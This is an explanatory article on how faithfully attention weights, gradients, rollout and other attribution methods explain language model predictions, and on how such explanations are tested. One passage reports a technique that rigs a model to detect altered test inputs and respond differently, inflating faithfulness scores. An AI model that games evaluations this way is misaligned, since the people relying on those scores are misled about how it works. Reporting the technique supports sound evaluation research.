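| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Treebank | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
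| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained alternative | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple classifier more than the weights it learned itself, and the alternatives were mostly much worse. Trained attention therefore tends to pick out words related to the label. But this doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words for a given prediction, since a good list of sentiment words would probably help the simple classifier too.

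*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that training a network to copy the original's predictions, mistakes included, pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. A failure to find different weights could therefore be a result of the training method rather than evidence that attention is reliable. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the procedure on question answering and inference and couldn't produce clearly different weights. Attention may matter more in those tasks, or the training may just not have worked.

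The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that their own results should make anyone cautious about seeking one true, faithful explanation in attention weights, and they defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations. The weights in these networks give a noisy indication of what a prediction depended on, which leave-one-out measures more directly.

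### Why raw weights mislead in deep transformers

All of these experiments used networks with one or two attention layers. A transformer, the design behind current language models, has dozens of layers, each with many attention heads that compute their own weights. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 1,024 heads, so there is no single heatmap to read. People usually average the heads or look only at the last layer.

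The mixing of information across positions that complicated the LSTM studies gets worse with depth. By the last layer, the vector at each position contains information from many other positions, so the last layer's attention weights can understate a token's importance. Suppose the input is "boring ok", and at the position of "ok" the last layer gives "boring" a weight of 0.1 and "ok" a weight of 0.9. If the layer below gave "boring" a weight of 0.6 at the same position, much of the information the last layer takes from "ok" came from "boring".

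A position's effect also depends on the length of its value vector. A head transforms each position's vector into a value vector, multiplies it by the attention weight, and adds up the results. A weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on one of length 2 adds a vector of length 0.4. The second position has five times the effect of the first with a quarter of the attention. For this reason, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the weights be multiplied by the lengths of the vectors.

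The first token in the text is often an attention sink. Softmax forces a head's weights to add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, and many models learn to put the excess weight on the first token, where it does little harm. A heatmap of raw weights can then show a start-of-text marker as the most important part of a film review. Leaving that token out and rescaling the other weights is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't fix the other two problems.

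### Rollout and relevance propagation

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, accounts for the mixing of information between tokens by tracing attention through all the layers. It averages the heads in each layer, then gives half of the weight to the position itself, because a transformer adds each layer's output to the vector already there. Multiplying the layers' attention matrices together gives the share of the final vector that traces back to each input token.

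In the two-token example, halving turns the last layer's weights at "ok" into 0.05 for "boring" and 0.95 for "ok", and the lower layer's into 0.3 and 0.7. The share of "boring" is therefore

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.335

instead of 0.1. The factor of 1 is there because the first token can attend only to itself.

In a model that reads from left to right, any credit that reaches the first token stays there, so over dozens of layers attention rollout assigns too much credit to the beginning of the text. It also ignores the value vectors, the feed-forward layers, and whether a word made the output more or less likely.

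Relevance propagation works backwards from the output through the model's computations. It treats the score of the chosen token as the total relevance and divides it layer by layer in proportion to what each input contributed. If a unit's value of 10 came from 2 × 3 + 1 × 4, its inputs receive 6 and 4. Ideally, the relevance of the input tokens adds up to the output score.

Relevance propagation has a simple rule for sums, but attention multiplies a weight by a value, and both depend on the input. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, extends the method to transformers by splitting the relevance of each such product equally between its two factors and using a linear approximation for softmax. It can therefore assign relevance both to the words that determined a head's attention weights and to the words whose content the head moved, and it needs only one backward pass.

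Sundararajan and colleagues had a more basic objection to older forms of relevance propagation. If scores are meant to show what the output depended on, they should be the same in two networks that always behave identically. The researchers built two small networks that give the same output for every input, and relevance propagation assigned different scores in each because it follows the individual steps of the calculation. Integrated gradients gave the same scores in both.

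Other methods combine attention with gradients. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes one of them, Grad-ELLM, as computing scores at each step of a generated answer.

### A 2026 method and its results

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) develops the backward approach further. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing the model's final vector with a stored vector for that token. The method passes the stored vector of the token being explained back through the layers, keeping the model's internal values as they were in the forward run. This produces a different version of the stored vector at each input position, and multiplying that version by the vector of the word at that position gives the word's importance score.

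If every step used exact derivatives, this method would be input × gradient, which counts products twice by crediting the full value of a × b to both a and b. Jantsch and colleagues therefore weight the routes through each layer so that the weights add up to 1. In an attention head, half of the credit follows the content the head moved and half follows the calculation of its attention weights.

They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with factual sentences to complete (Known 1000), questions about a supplied paragraph (SQuAD) and film reviews (IMDB). They replaced the top-ranked tokens' vectors with zeros and measured the probability of the correct next token, which should fall. They then kept only the top-ranked tokens, in which case the probability should stay high. The table shows the second result minus the first, averaged over different numbers of tokens, so higher is better.

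| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Input × gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention, average | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

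The new method has the highest total on every dataset. Its lead is large for film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, and small for questions about a paragraph, where one short span contains the answer. Jantsch and colleagues report the same ordering of methods on five other models, including Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-32B.

Raw attention did surprisingly well, beating plain gradients in every comparison. When the test removed only the top-ranked tokens, it also slightly beat the new method on two of the three datasets. Attention may suit these tasks because they largely involve retrieving information from one place in the text. Rollout, which is meant to improve on raw attention, did worse than it on all three datasets, possibly because it assigns so much importance to early tokens.

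Plain gradients were little better than a random ranking, and sometimes worse. This weakens one of the arguments from 2019, because disagreement with gradients is weak evidence against attention in a model where gradients rank tokens so badly. It doesn't affect the comparison with leave-one-out. The result also seems to conflict with *Jacobian Scopes*, but that paper used different gradient scores, models and tests, so the poor result for plain saliency doesn't necessarily apply to every method that uses derivatives.

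The new method's lead comes with some caveats. The main comparison leaves out AttnLRP, the most closely related method, whose treatment of softmax the new method borrows. The test replaces tokens with zero vectors, which the model never saw in training. The new method's scores also don't add up to the output they are meant to explain. On a measure of that discrepancy, where 0 is perfect, the method got 0.73 and input × gradient got 1.01, so the scores are safer to use for ranking tokens than for measuring each token's share of the output.

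The time savings are more convincing. Explaining the SQuAD examples took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching, which runs the model again for each part it tests. The short factual sentences took only 5 seconds, compared with 15 for activation patching, so there is little reason to avoid the extra runs when the text is short.

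## Testing whether an importance ranking is faithful

An importance ranking can't be checked against a correct answer, because nobody knows which words a trained network used. People can mark the words that justify a label, and *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected such marks for seven datasets. But agreement with these marks measures how plausible a ranking is to people, which can differ from how faithful it is to the model. On ERASER's film reviews, attention matched the human marks better than LIME did, yet removing LIME's top-ranked words lowered the model's confidence more than removing attention's. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared human marks with a measure of faithfulness for three language models and found no detectable correlation.

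Researchers have no record of which words actually drove a prediction, so they test importance rankings in other ways. Most remove the top-ranked words and measure how the output changes. Others retrain the model on data without those words, or train a model to depend on words they have chosen and check whether the ranking finds them.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and label flips

Let R be the k top-ranked words of a text x, and let p be the probability of the label the model originally predicted. DeYoung and colleagues define two scores:

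comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing the top-ranked words greatly lowers the probability the model gives its original prediction. It should also have low sufficiency, meaning that keeping only those words lowers that probability very little.

Suppose a model gives "The movie was boring but visually ok" a 0.88 probability of being negative, and two methods disagree about which two words are most important. This probability and the others in the table are invented.

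| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Top two words | boring, but | movie, but |
| Text without them | The movie was visually ok | The was boring visually ok |
| Probability of "negative" | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.88 − 0.15 = 0.73 | 0.88 − 0.80 = 0.08 |
| Text with only them | boring but | movie but |
| Probability of "negative" | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Sufficiency | 0.88 − 0.90 = −0.02 | 0.88 − 0.55 = 0.33 |

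Ranking A is better on both measures. Its sufficiency is slightly negative because the full comment also contains mild praise, which lowers the model's confidence. The measures can disagree. If a review calls a film "boring" and "dull", a ranking that places only "boring" near the top may do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness, because removing "boring" leaves "dull" in the text.

The scores depend on k, so DeYoung and colleagues also average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens:

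average comprehensiveness = (1/6) × Σ [p(x) − p(x without the top k per cent)]

The sum has a sixth term, for removing no tokens, that is always 0. These sizes suit long documents better than short ones. The sentence pairs in e-SNLI, one of the ERASER datasets, average 16 tokens, so 5 per cent of an average pair is less than one token.

A label-flip test counts how many words must go before the answer changes:

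flip point = smallest k for which label(x without the top k words) ≠ label(x)

If deleting "boring" alone lowers the probability to 0.30, ranking A has a flip point of 1, meaning that deleting its top word is enough to change the prediction. With ranking B, the prediction probably wouldn't change until "boring" was deleted. Flip tests work even for a model that returns only text.

A deletion curve shows the effect of removing more and more of the text in ranked order. It can plot the label's probability or, over N texts, the share of labels that have flipped:

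F(k) = (1/N) × number of texts where label(x without the top k per cent) ≠ label(x)

A larger area under F means labels flipped earlier. An insertion curve starts with an empty text and adds the top-ranked words first, so a smaller area is better.

These formulas need only a set of words, so they also work for a list of important words that a model writes itself. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) scored ChatGPT's lists on faithfulness metrics. The redaction check uses the same idea by hiding the named words and asking the model again.

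### When the test resembles the explanation

Xin Huang and Antoni Chan computed deletion curves in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, removing 5 per cent of the tokens at a time. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Value Zeroing did best, with an average area of 0.286 against 0.231 for a random ranking. Value Zeroing resembles the deletion test itself, since it blanks each token's representation in turn and measures the effect.

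Huang and Chan acknowledge that Value Zeroing should in theory be the best possible method when the test measures changes in probability. Strictly, this holds only for the first token removed, because later removals can interact, and only if the test blanks the token the same way Value Zeroing does. Counting how often the prediction flips weakens the advantage further, and with a Mistral model attention beat Value Zeroing by 0.302 to 0.283. The ERASER results are similar in that LIME, which also works by removing words, had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets.

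A method that directly measures the drop in the prediction when words are removed should win a test of that drop. This is hardly a problem for someone who wants to know which words the prediction depends on, but it matters when someone uses the result to dismiss a method that measures credit. A fairer comparison removes words in a way that none of the competing methods used, for example by replacing words instead of deleting them when testing a deletion-based ranking.

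Developers can also raise the scores without improving the explanations. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds an algorithm to a model that detects texts the test has altered and changes the model's response to them. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness score of a random ranking from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score stayed at 58.2. High scores are therefore weak evidence of faithfulness when the developer reporting them had a reason to want them.

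### How much text the test leaves in place

The soft tests that Zhao and Shan used for ReAGent treat each importance score as a probability. In the sufficiency test, a token with a score of 0.8 keeps its vector 80 per cent of the time and otherwise gets a vector of zeros. The comprehensiveness test reverses the probabilities, so the same token keeps its vector only 20 per cent of the time. The tests then measure the distance D between the model's next-token probabilities for the altered and original texts:

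soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D / D₀

D₀ is the distance when every vector is zero. Higher is better for both scores, unlike ERASER's sufficiency.

Huang and Chan noticed that when a method's scores are higher on average, the sufficiency test keeps more of the text and the comprehensiveness test removes more of it. Suppose one method scores three words 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.64, 0.16 and 0.09. The rankings are identical, but the sufficiency test keeps an average of 1.5 words for the first method and 0.89 for the second.

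The effect was large on IMDB film reviews. Random scores kept an average of 80 words, while plain gradients kept 21. Soft sufficiency was 0.132 for the random scores and 0.087 for the gradients, so the test rated random numbers as the better explanation.

The correction, which Huang and Chan published in January 2026, raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

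(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens. In the three-word example, setting the target to 0.5 leaves the first method's scores unchanged and replaces the second's with their square roots, so the two sets become identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

They also introduce a method of their own, Grad-ELLM, which scores input token i each time the model generates a token:

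Hᵢ = max(0, Σ w_c λᵢ v_ic)

The sum runs over the numbers c in the token's value vector v, which holds the content that an attention layer can pass on. The weight w_c is the gradient of the generated token's score with respect to the matching number in the attention layer's output. The weight λᵢ measures how well the token matches the layer's query. Grad-ELLM rescales these match scores to run from 0 to 1 instead of applying softmax, which would concentrate the weight on a few tokens. It then combines the results from several layers.

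Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models under the corrected test, with 0.919 on Llama and 0.520 on Mistral. The details make both wins less convincing. On Mistral, randomly assigned importance scores reached 0.499. On Llama, the lead comes from one question-answering dataset, BoolQ, where comprehensiveness is several times higher than on the other datasets. On the other four, attention and Value Zeroing averaged 0.57 and Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures they report. On sufficiency, Grad-ELLM came seventh of nine on both models.

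Its speed is a clearer advantage, as it took 0.32 seconds per film review on Llama, compared with 45 seconds for Value Zeroing. The correction seems more valuable than the method, since it applies to any comparison that uses soft tests. However, the correction doesn't solve the problem that zero vectors are unlike the inputs the model was trained on.

### When the way of removing words changes the result

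*ICE*, published in March 2026, tests whether the top 20 per cent of tokens preserve a prediction better than random tokens do. Basu and Chakraborty keep those tokens, alter the rest and calculate

retention = (s(altered text) − s(empty text)) / (s(full text) − s(empty text))

where s is the prediction score. They repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats, so a useless ranking should get about 50.

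The tokens an explanation did not select can be deleted or replaced with tokens from other examples, after filtering out words that give away a label. The second method is called retrieval infill. In one example, the explanation for "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deletion leaves "gorgeous seductive", with a retention of 0.79 and a win rate of 92 per cent. Infill produces "gorgeous a seductive an", with a retention of 0.39 and a win rate of 68 per cent.

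Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, using 500 examples per dataset. The table shows some of the win rates.

| Model, task and method | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI, attention | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI, gradient | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.2, IMDB, attention | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI, attention | 77.3 | 77.5 |

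For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, attention looks slightly better than gradients under deletion but far worse under infill. Gaps that large between deletion and infill were unusual, and the median gap on short texts was 1.7 points. However, switching between deletion and infill moved attention across the 55 per cent threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 comparisons, which is still too often to rely on a single test of whether an explanation is faithful.

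Comparison with the random sets also revealed failures that raw scores alone would not show. In 18 of the 56 English tests that used deletion, the explanation had a win rate below 50 per cent. Most of these explanations came from gradients, which often ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest. Several of the 18 win rates were within three points of 50, so it is more accurate to call those explanations "no better than random" than "worse than random".

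Basu and Chakraborty made a similar comparison with larger models, removing steps from written reasoning instead of words. ERASER-style comprehensiveness and win rates led to different conclusions in 53 cases, and in 49 of those only the conclusion from comprehensiveness was positive. One Llama model had a comprehensiveness of 0.86 but a win rate of 20 per cent. Removing almost any step damaged the output, so high comprehensiveness was weak evidence of which steps mattered.

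Results varied even more across French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic, where win rates for attention ranged from 12.0 to 82.7 per cent. Both extremes came from German, with different models and different ways of altering the text. The datasets also differed between languages, so Basu and Chakraborty translated the same English film comments into French and German. Switching from the original datasets to the translations raised GPT-2's win rate from 15.8 to 37.6 per cent in French and lowered it from 52.4 to 34.1 per cent in German, so most of German's apparent advantage over French had come from the data.

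Changing the prompt's wording had a similar effect. On English film comments, GPT-2's win rate for attention was 72.7 per cent with a standard prompt and 43.4 per cent with a minimal one. A faithfulness score is therefore specific to the model, task, prompt and method of removing words used in the test.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two ways of removing words, comparing each with random sets of words, and treating any disagreement as uncertainty. This is good advice, but the comparison with random sets is a weak test, because a ranking can do better than random sets 90 per cent of the time and still miss the most important word.

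### Retraining without the top-ranked words

A model trained on texts with masked tokens is less likely to react to the masking itself. A test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") therefore masks the top-ranked 10 per cent of tokens throughout a dataset, trains a new model on the result, and repeats this for 20 per cent, 30 per cent and so on. If the ranking is faithful, the new models should do worse than models trained with random tokens masked.

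*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) points out that ROAR fails when words are redundant. For example, given the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a model may rely on "great" and ignore "liked", so a faithful explanation ranks only "great" highly. After ROAR masks "great", the retrained model can learn from "liked" and perform just as well, which makes the faithful explanation look wrong.

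Their version, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the importance scores after each round of retraining. Once "great" has gone, the new model relies on "liked", a faithful method ranks it highly, and the next round masks it. They summarise the results as

faithfulness = area between the random curve and the method's curve / area between the random curve and performance with everything masked

A score of 0 means no better than random masking, and a negative score means worse. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, for an LSTM with attention and for RoBERTa.

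| Dataset and method | LSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, gradient | 3.1 | 25.4 |
| IMDB, integrated gradients | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| SNLI, gradient | 18.7 | 50.7 |
| SNLI, integrated gradients | −13.9 | 56.7 |

No method was consistently best across the eight datasets. Integrated gradients needed about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients, and Madsen and colleagues found that the extra computation was rarely worthwhile. Attention, which they tested only in the LSTM, was among the best methods on most datasets.

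Masking can also leak the correct label. If a method masks "bad" in negative reviews and leaves it in positive ones, a model retrained on the masked text can learn that any visible "bad" means a positive review. This makes a faithful method look worse than it is.

A larger limitation is that each round tests a new model. Recursive ROAR shows how well a method tends to work for a type of network on a task, and Madsen and colleagues say that it can't assess one particular trained model. It also requires training many models, which is impractical for large language models.

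### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues came closest to an answer key by training models to depend on words they had chosen. Their procedure has five main steps:

1. Choose a rule, such as "a text containing the invented token #1 is positive".
2. Insert the tokens into copies of real examples, label the copies by the rule, and add them to the training data, making it 20 per cent larger.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
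4. Test both models on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first should score nearly 100 per cent and the second should do no better than chance.
5. Check whether each explanation method puts the planted tokens at the top.

The fourth step matters most because it shows that the model learned the rule and that nothing else in those texts predicts the label. In the experiments, models trained on mixed data were at least 99.7 per cent accurate on the shortcut texts, while those trained on the original data were 50 per cent accurate.

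Bastings and colleagues tried three kinds of shortcut: a single token, a token that counted only when a second token was also present, and the order of two tokens. They measured precision, the share of the top k tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. The table shows precision on short comments about films.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair |
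|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Input × gradient | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Plain gradients were nearly perfect for BERT but found only about half of the ordered pairs in the LSTM. Input × gradient had the opposite pattern. Small choices in how a method was applied also changed the results. Averaging the signed values in BERT's gradient, instead of taking its length, lowered precision on the single token from 0.99 to about 0.4. The integrated gradients figures for BERT use the mask token as the baseline, and a baseline of zeros lowered both figures to about 0.3.

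Precision doesn't show how far down the ranking a missed token is, so Bastings and colleagues also recorded how many top-ranked tokens a reader would have to check to find the whole shortcut. For ordered pairs in toxic comments, two ways of summarising the LSTM's gradient had similar precision (0.56 and 0.60), but one required checking 13 tokens and the other 21.

Madsen and colleagues consider planted shortcuts the most valid of the earlier tests they review, but point out that a model may behave very differently on texts without a shortcut. An invented token that decides the label is also easier to detect than sarcasm or faint praise. The test is most useful to a developer who suspects a particular kind of shortcut and can fine-tune a copy of the model with one planted. The near-perfect result for BERT is no reason to trust plain gradients on Llama, where Jantsch and colleagues found them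 little better than random.

### A limit on Shapley values and integrated gradients

Some methods have limits that no test can remove. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves one such limit for all methods that are complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

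Suppose someone uses an input's score to decide whether a small increase in that input would raise or lower the output. They can be right about all the models that rise, or about all those that fall, but the theorem limits how well they can do on both:

worst-case success on rising models + worst-case success on falling models ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the score is no better than guessing. The same limit holds for any two ways a model might behave near the input.

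A complete method's score reflects the total change in output between the baseline and the input, so it may not show how the output responds to a small change at the input. For example, let f(x) = x, and let g(x) be the smaller of 3x and 2 − x. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, both functions go from 0 to 1, so a complete method gives x a score of 1 in each. But raising x slightly above 1 increases f and decreases g.

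The proof requires that the input can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes being considered. It also requires a class of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, and ordinary neural networks are such a class. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to inputs with more than a few possible values.

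Word vectors vary continuously, so the theorem seems to cover integrated gradients on a language model. It doesn't directly cover Shapley values that treat each word as either present or absent. The practical warning still applies, because "dull" received a credit of 1.5 in the toy scorer example even though deleting it changed nothing.

The theorem also concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but none with text. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

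Several things remain possible. All the methods work for linear models, and gradients correctly describe sufficiently small changes. For anything larger, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the model. If a model's output can't change faster than its input, n runs at random points detect a relevant effect of a single input with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the size of the change in the input, ε is the smallest effect that matters, and L limits how fast the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs detect the effect 92 per cent of the time. For ten inputs changing together, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect it more than 90 per cent of the time. Dependence on one word is much easier to check, since deleting it takes one extra run.

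*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, and its proof was checked in Lean. When features carry overlapping information, equally good models can rely on different ones, so no complete ranking can be faithful to each model and stay the same across them. For example, one network may use "boring" and its retrained copy "dull". The paper proposes averaging scores over many models and leaving the overlapping features unranked against each other. This suits questions about a dataset better than questions about one deployed model, whose explanation should change if the model does.

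### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use importance scores at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all said the raw scores of different methods aren't comparable, so they instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign.

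Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, including

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

rank agreement = number of features in the same position in both lists / k

One study compared six methods on an LSTM that sorts news stories by topic, using the top 11 words. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, partly because the measure is very strict. If two lists are identical except that one has a new word at the top, which pushes every other word down a place, they share 10 of 11 words but have a rank agreement of 0. The other measures also showed severe disagreement, though. Feature agreement was only 0.61 even for gradients and input × gradient, which are closely related.

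Krishna and colleagues then showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This makes the explanations more convenient, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Choosing the words that most methods rank highly has the same weakness, especially when several methods use gradients and may share errors.

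If two methods conflict, a practitioner should first check whether they measure the same thing, since one that measures sensitivity and one that measures credit may disagree without either being wrong. If the question is what the output depended on, the practitioner should then test each ranking on the model and task in question, removing words in two different ways and comparing the effect with that of removing random sets of words. For a single prediction, it is often quicker to test the disputed words directly. If one method ranks "eastwood" first and another ranks it last, the practitioner can delete the name in one run and replace it with another actor's in a second. If neither changes the prediction, the practitioner should also remove any other words that identify the same person before concluding that the name didn't matter.

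## Asking the model to name the important words

Most chatbots will answer a user who asks which words mattered. The reply looks much like the output of leave-one-out or LIME, and the same tests apply to it, but the model writes it in the same way as any other text. The procedure is short:

1. Give the model the text and the task, such as labelling a film comment positive or negative.
2. Ask for either a score for every word or a short list of the most important words.
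3. Ask for them either before the label or after it.
4. Check the reply against the text, because models sometimes skip words or name words that aren't there.

### Scores or a short list

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Shiyuan Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to score every word and punctuation mark from −1, for negative sentiment, to 1, for positive sentiment. This scale measures the feeling a word expresses, which isn't quite the same as how much the label depended on that word. ChatGPT also applied the scale inconsistently. It labelled as negative a comment that even die-hard fans of Japanese animation would find a film a challenge, but it gave none of the comment's words a negative score. "Animation" got 0.6 and "challenge" got 0.4.

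Long lists also give the model more chances to make mistakes. In a printed example that ends "You experience it as you watch", ChatGPT gives no score for the last "you".

A short list of words is closer to how people explain themselves. Without being told to, ChatGPT justified a positive label for a *Lord of the Rings* review by quoting "gorgeously elaborate" and two other phrases. The prompt can set the length of the list or let the model choose it. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) tried both in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*. When they set the length, they asked for as many words as human annotators had marked. They note that models can return the wrong number of words or words that don't appear in the input.

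One example pairs "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" with the claim that ten children are playing. The annotators marked "five" and "ten" as the words that make the sentences contradict each other. GPT-4 Turbo named "children" and "ten", and Llama-3-8B named "children" and "playing", which appear in both sentences.

Asking for a fixed number of words makes the lists easier to compare, because a list of every word in the text can't miss an important one. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that a model can get a perfect score on one common test of written explanations by repeating its whole input.

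The two formats can also give different answers for the same text. The sentence that ends "You experience it as you watch" describes a film that takes viewers inside the rhythms of its subject. ChatGPT's short list for it was "rhythms", "experience" and "watch". When Huang and colleagues asked for scores, ChatGPT gave "watch" 0.4, below "inside" at 0.6 and "film" and "subject" at 0.5.

### Before or after the prediction

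A language model writes each token on the basis of everything before it, so the order of the reply matters. If x is the text, e the named words and y the label, the probability of the whole reply is

words first: P(e | x) × P(y | x, e)

label first: P(y | x) × P(e | x, y)

The model's list of important words can influence the label only if the model writes the list before it predicts the label, because the list is then part of the text from which it predicts.

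Siegel and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, meaning that the prediction depended on the written explanation, from explanatory faithfulness, meaning that the explanation reflects how the model decided. An explanation must come before the answer to be causally faithful, but it can accurately describe how the model decided even if it comes afterward, just as a person can correctly explain a decision after making it.

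Naming words first doesn't force the model to rely only on them, because the original text is still in the prompt. The model could name "boring" and then choose "negative" mainly because of "but". *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that the explain-then-predict design requires an explanation to contain enough information to predict the label. This requirement applied to the original version, which Camburu and colleagues built in 2018, because it predicted the label from the explanation alone. It doesn't apply when the prompt also includes the whole review.

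Naming the important words before giving the label can also change what the prediction depends on. Once the model lists "boring", the word appears twice in the text before the label, and the repetition may make "negative" more likely. Siegel and colleagues found that models tended to be more confident in labels they wrote after an explanation.

A model that labels the text first may then choose words and scores that justify the label. Huang and colleagues print two sets of scores for a review that praises a "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier". "Conflicted" got −0.5 when ChatGPT wrote the scores first and 0.8 when it wrote them after labelling the review positive. The order may not be the only reason for the difference, because Huang and colleagues also worded the two prompts differently. They asked for the importance of each word in the first prompt and its importance to the classification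 in the second.

Even when the model gives the label first, asking for an explanation in the same prompt can affect the label. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give this as one reason to doubt that such explanations are faithful. Asking for the label alone, then asking about the words in a second message, easily avoids the problem. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, did this for film reviews and for news articles about forced labour. The label is then the one the model would have given anyway, so this order seems best for explaining a prediction that someone has already received.

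Some evidence favours explaining before answering, but it comes from free-text explanations, not lists of words. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then asked GPT-5-mini to predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while a concise explanation written afterwards raised it by only 3 to 4 points.

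The explanations differed in form as well as order, since one was step-by-step reasoning and the other a brief justification. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage rather than about how Llama in particular reached its answer.

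### The ChatGPT experiment of 2023

Huang and colleagues describe their study as the first rigorous assessment of importance scores that a language model writes about its own predictions. The version of ChatGPT they tested is now long out of date, but the study is still useful because it shows how the comparison works and where it can fail.

They took 100 sentences from the test set of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and wrote four prompts, which asked for either word scores or a short list of words, given either before or after the label. Every prompt also asked for ChatGPT's confidence as a number from 0 to 1, because they had no access to its token probabilities. ChatGPT sometimes refused to judge sentences with words missing, so they told it to do its best even if a sentence made no sense.

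ChatGPT labelled 92 per cent of the sentences correctly when the prompt asked only for a label and a confidence. Every prompt that asked for an explanation lowered its accuracy.

| Type of explanation | Explanation first | Label first |
|---|---|---|
| Score for every word | 85% | 88% |
| Short list | 80% | 83% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that a score for each word can't adequately represent the reasoning behind a sentiment label, so ChatGPT predicts worse when it has to rely on such scores. By contrast, writing out the steps often helps with mathematics. The gap between 85 and 88 per cent is only three sentences, too few to settle which order is better. The drop from 92 to 80 per cent is harder to attribute to chance.

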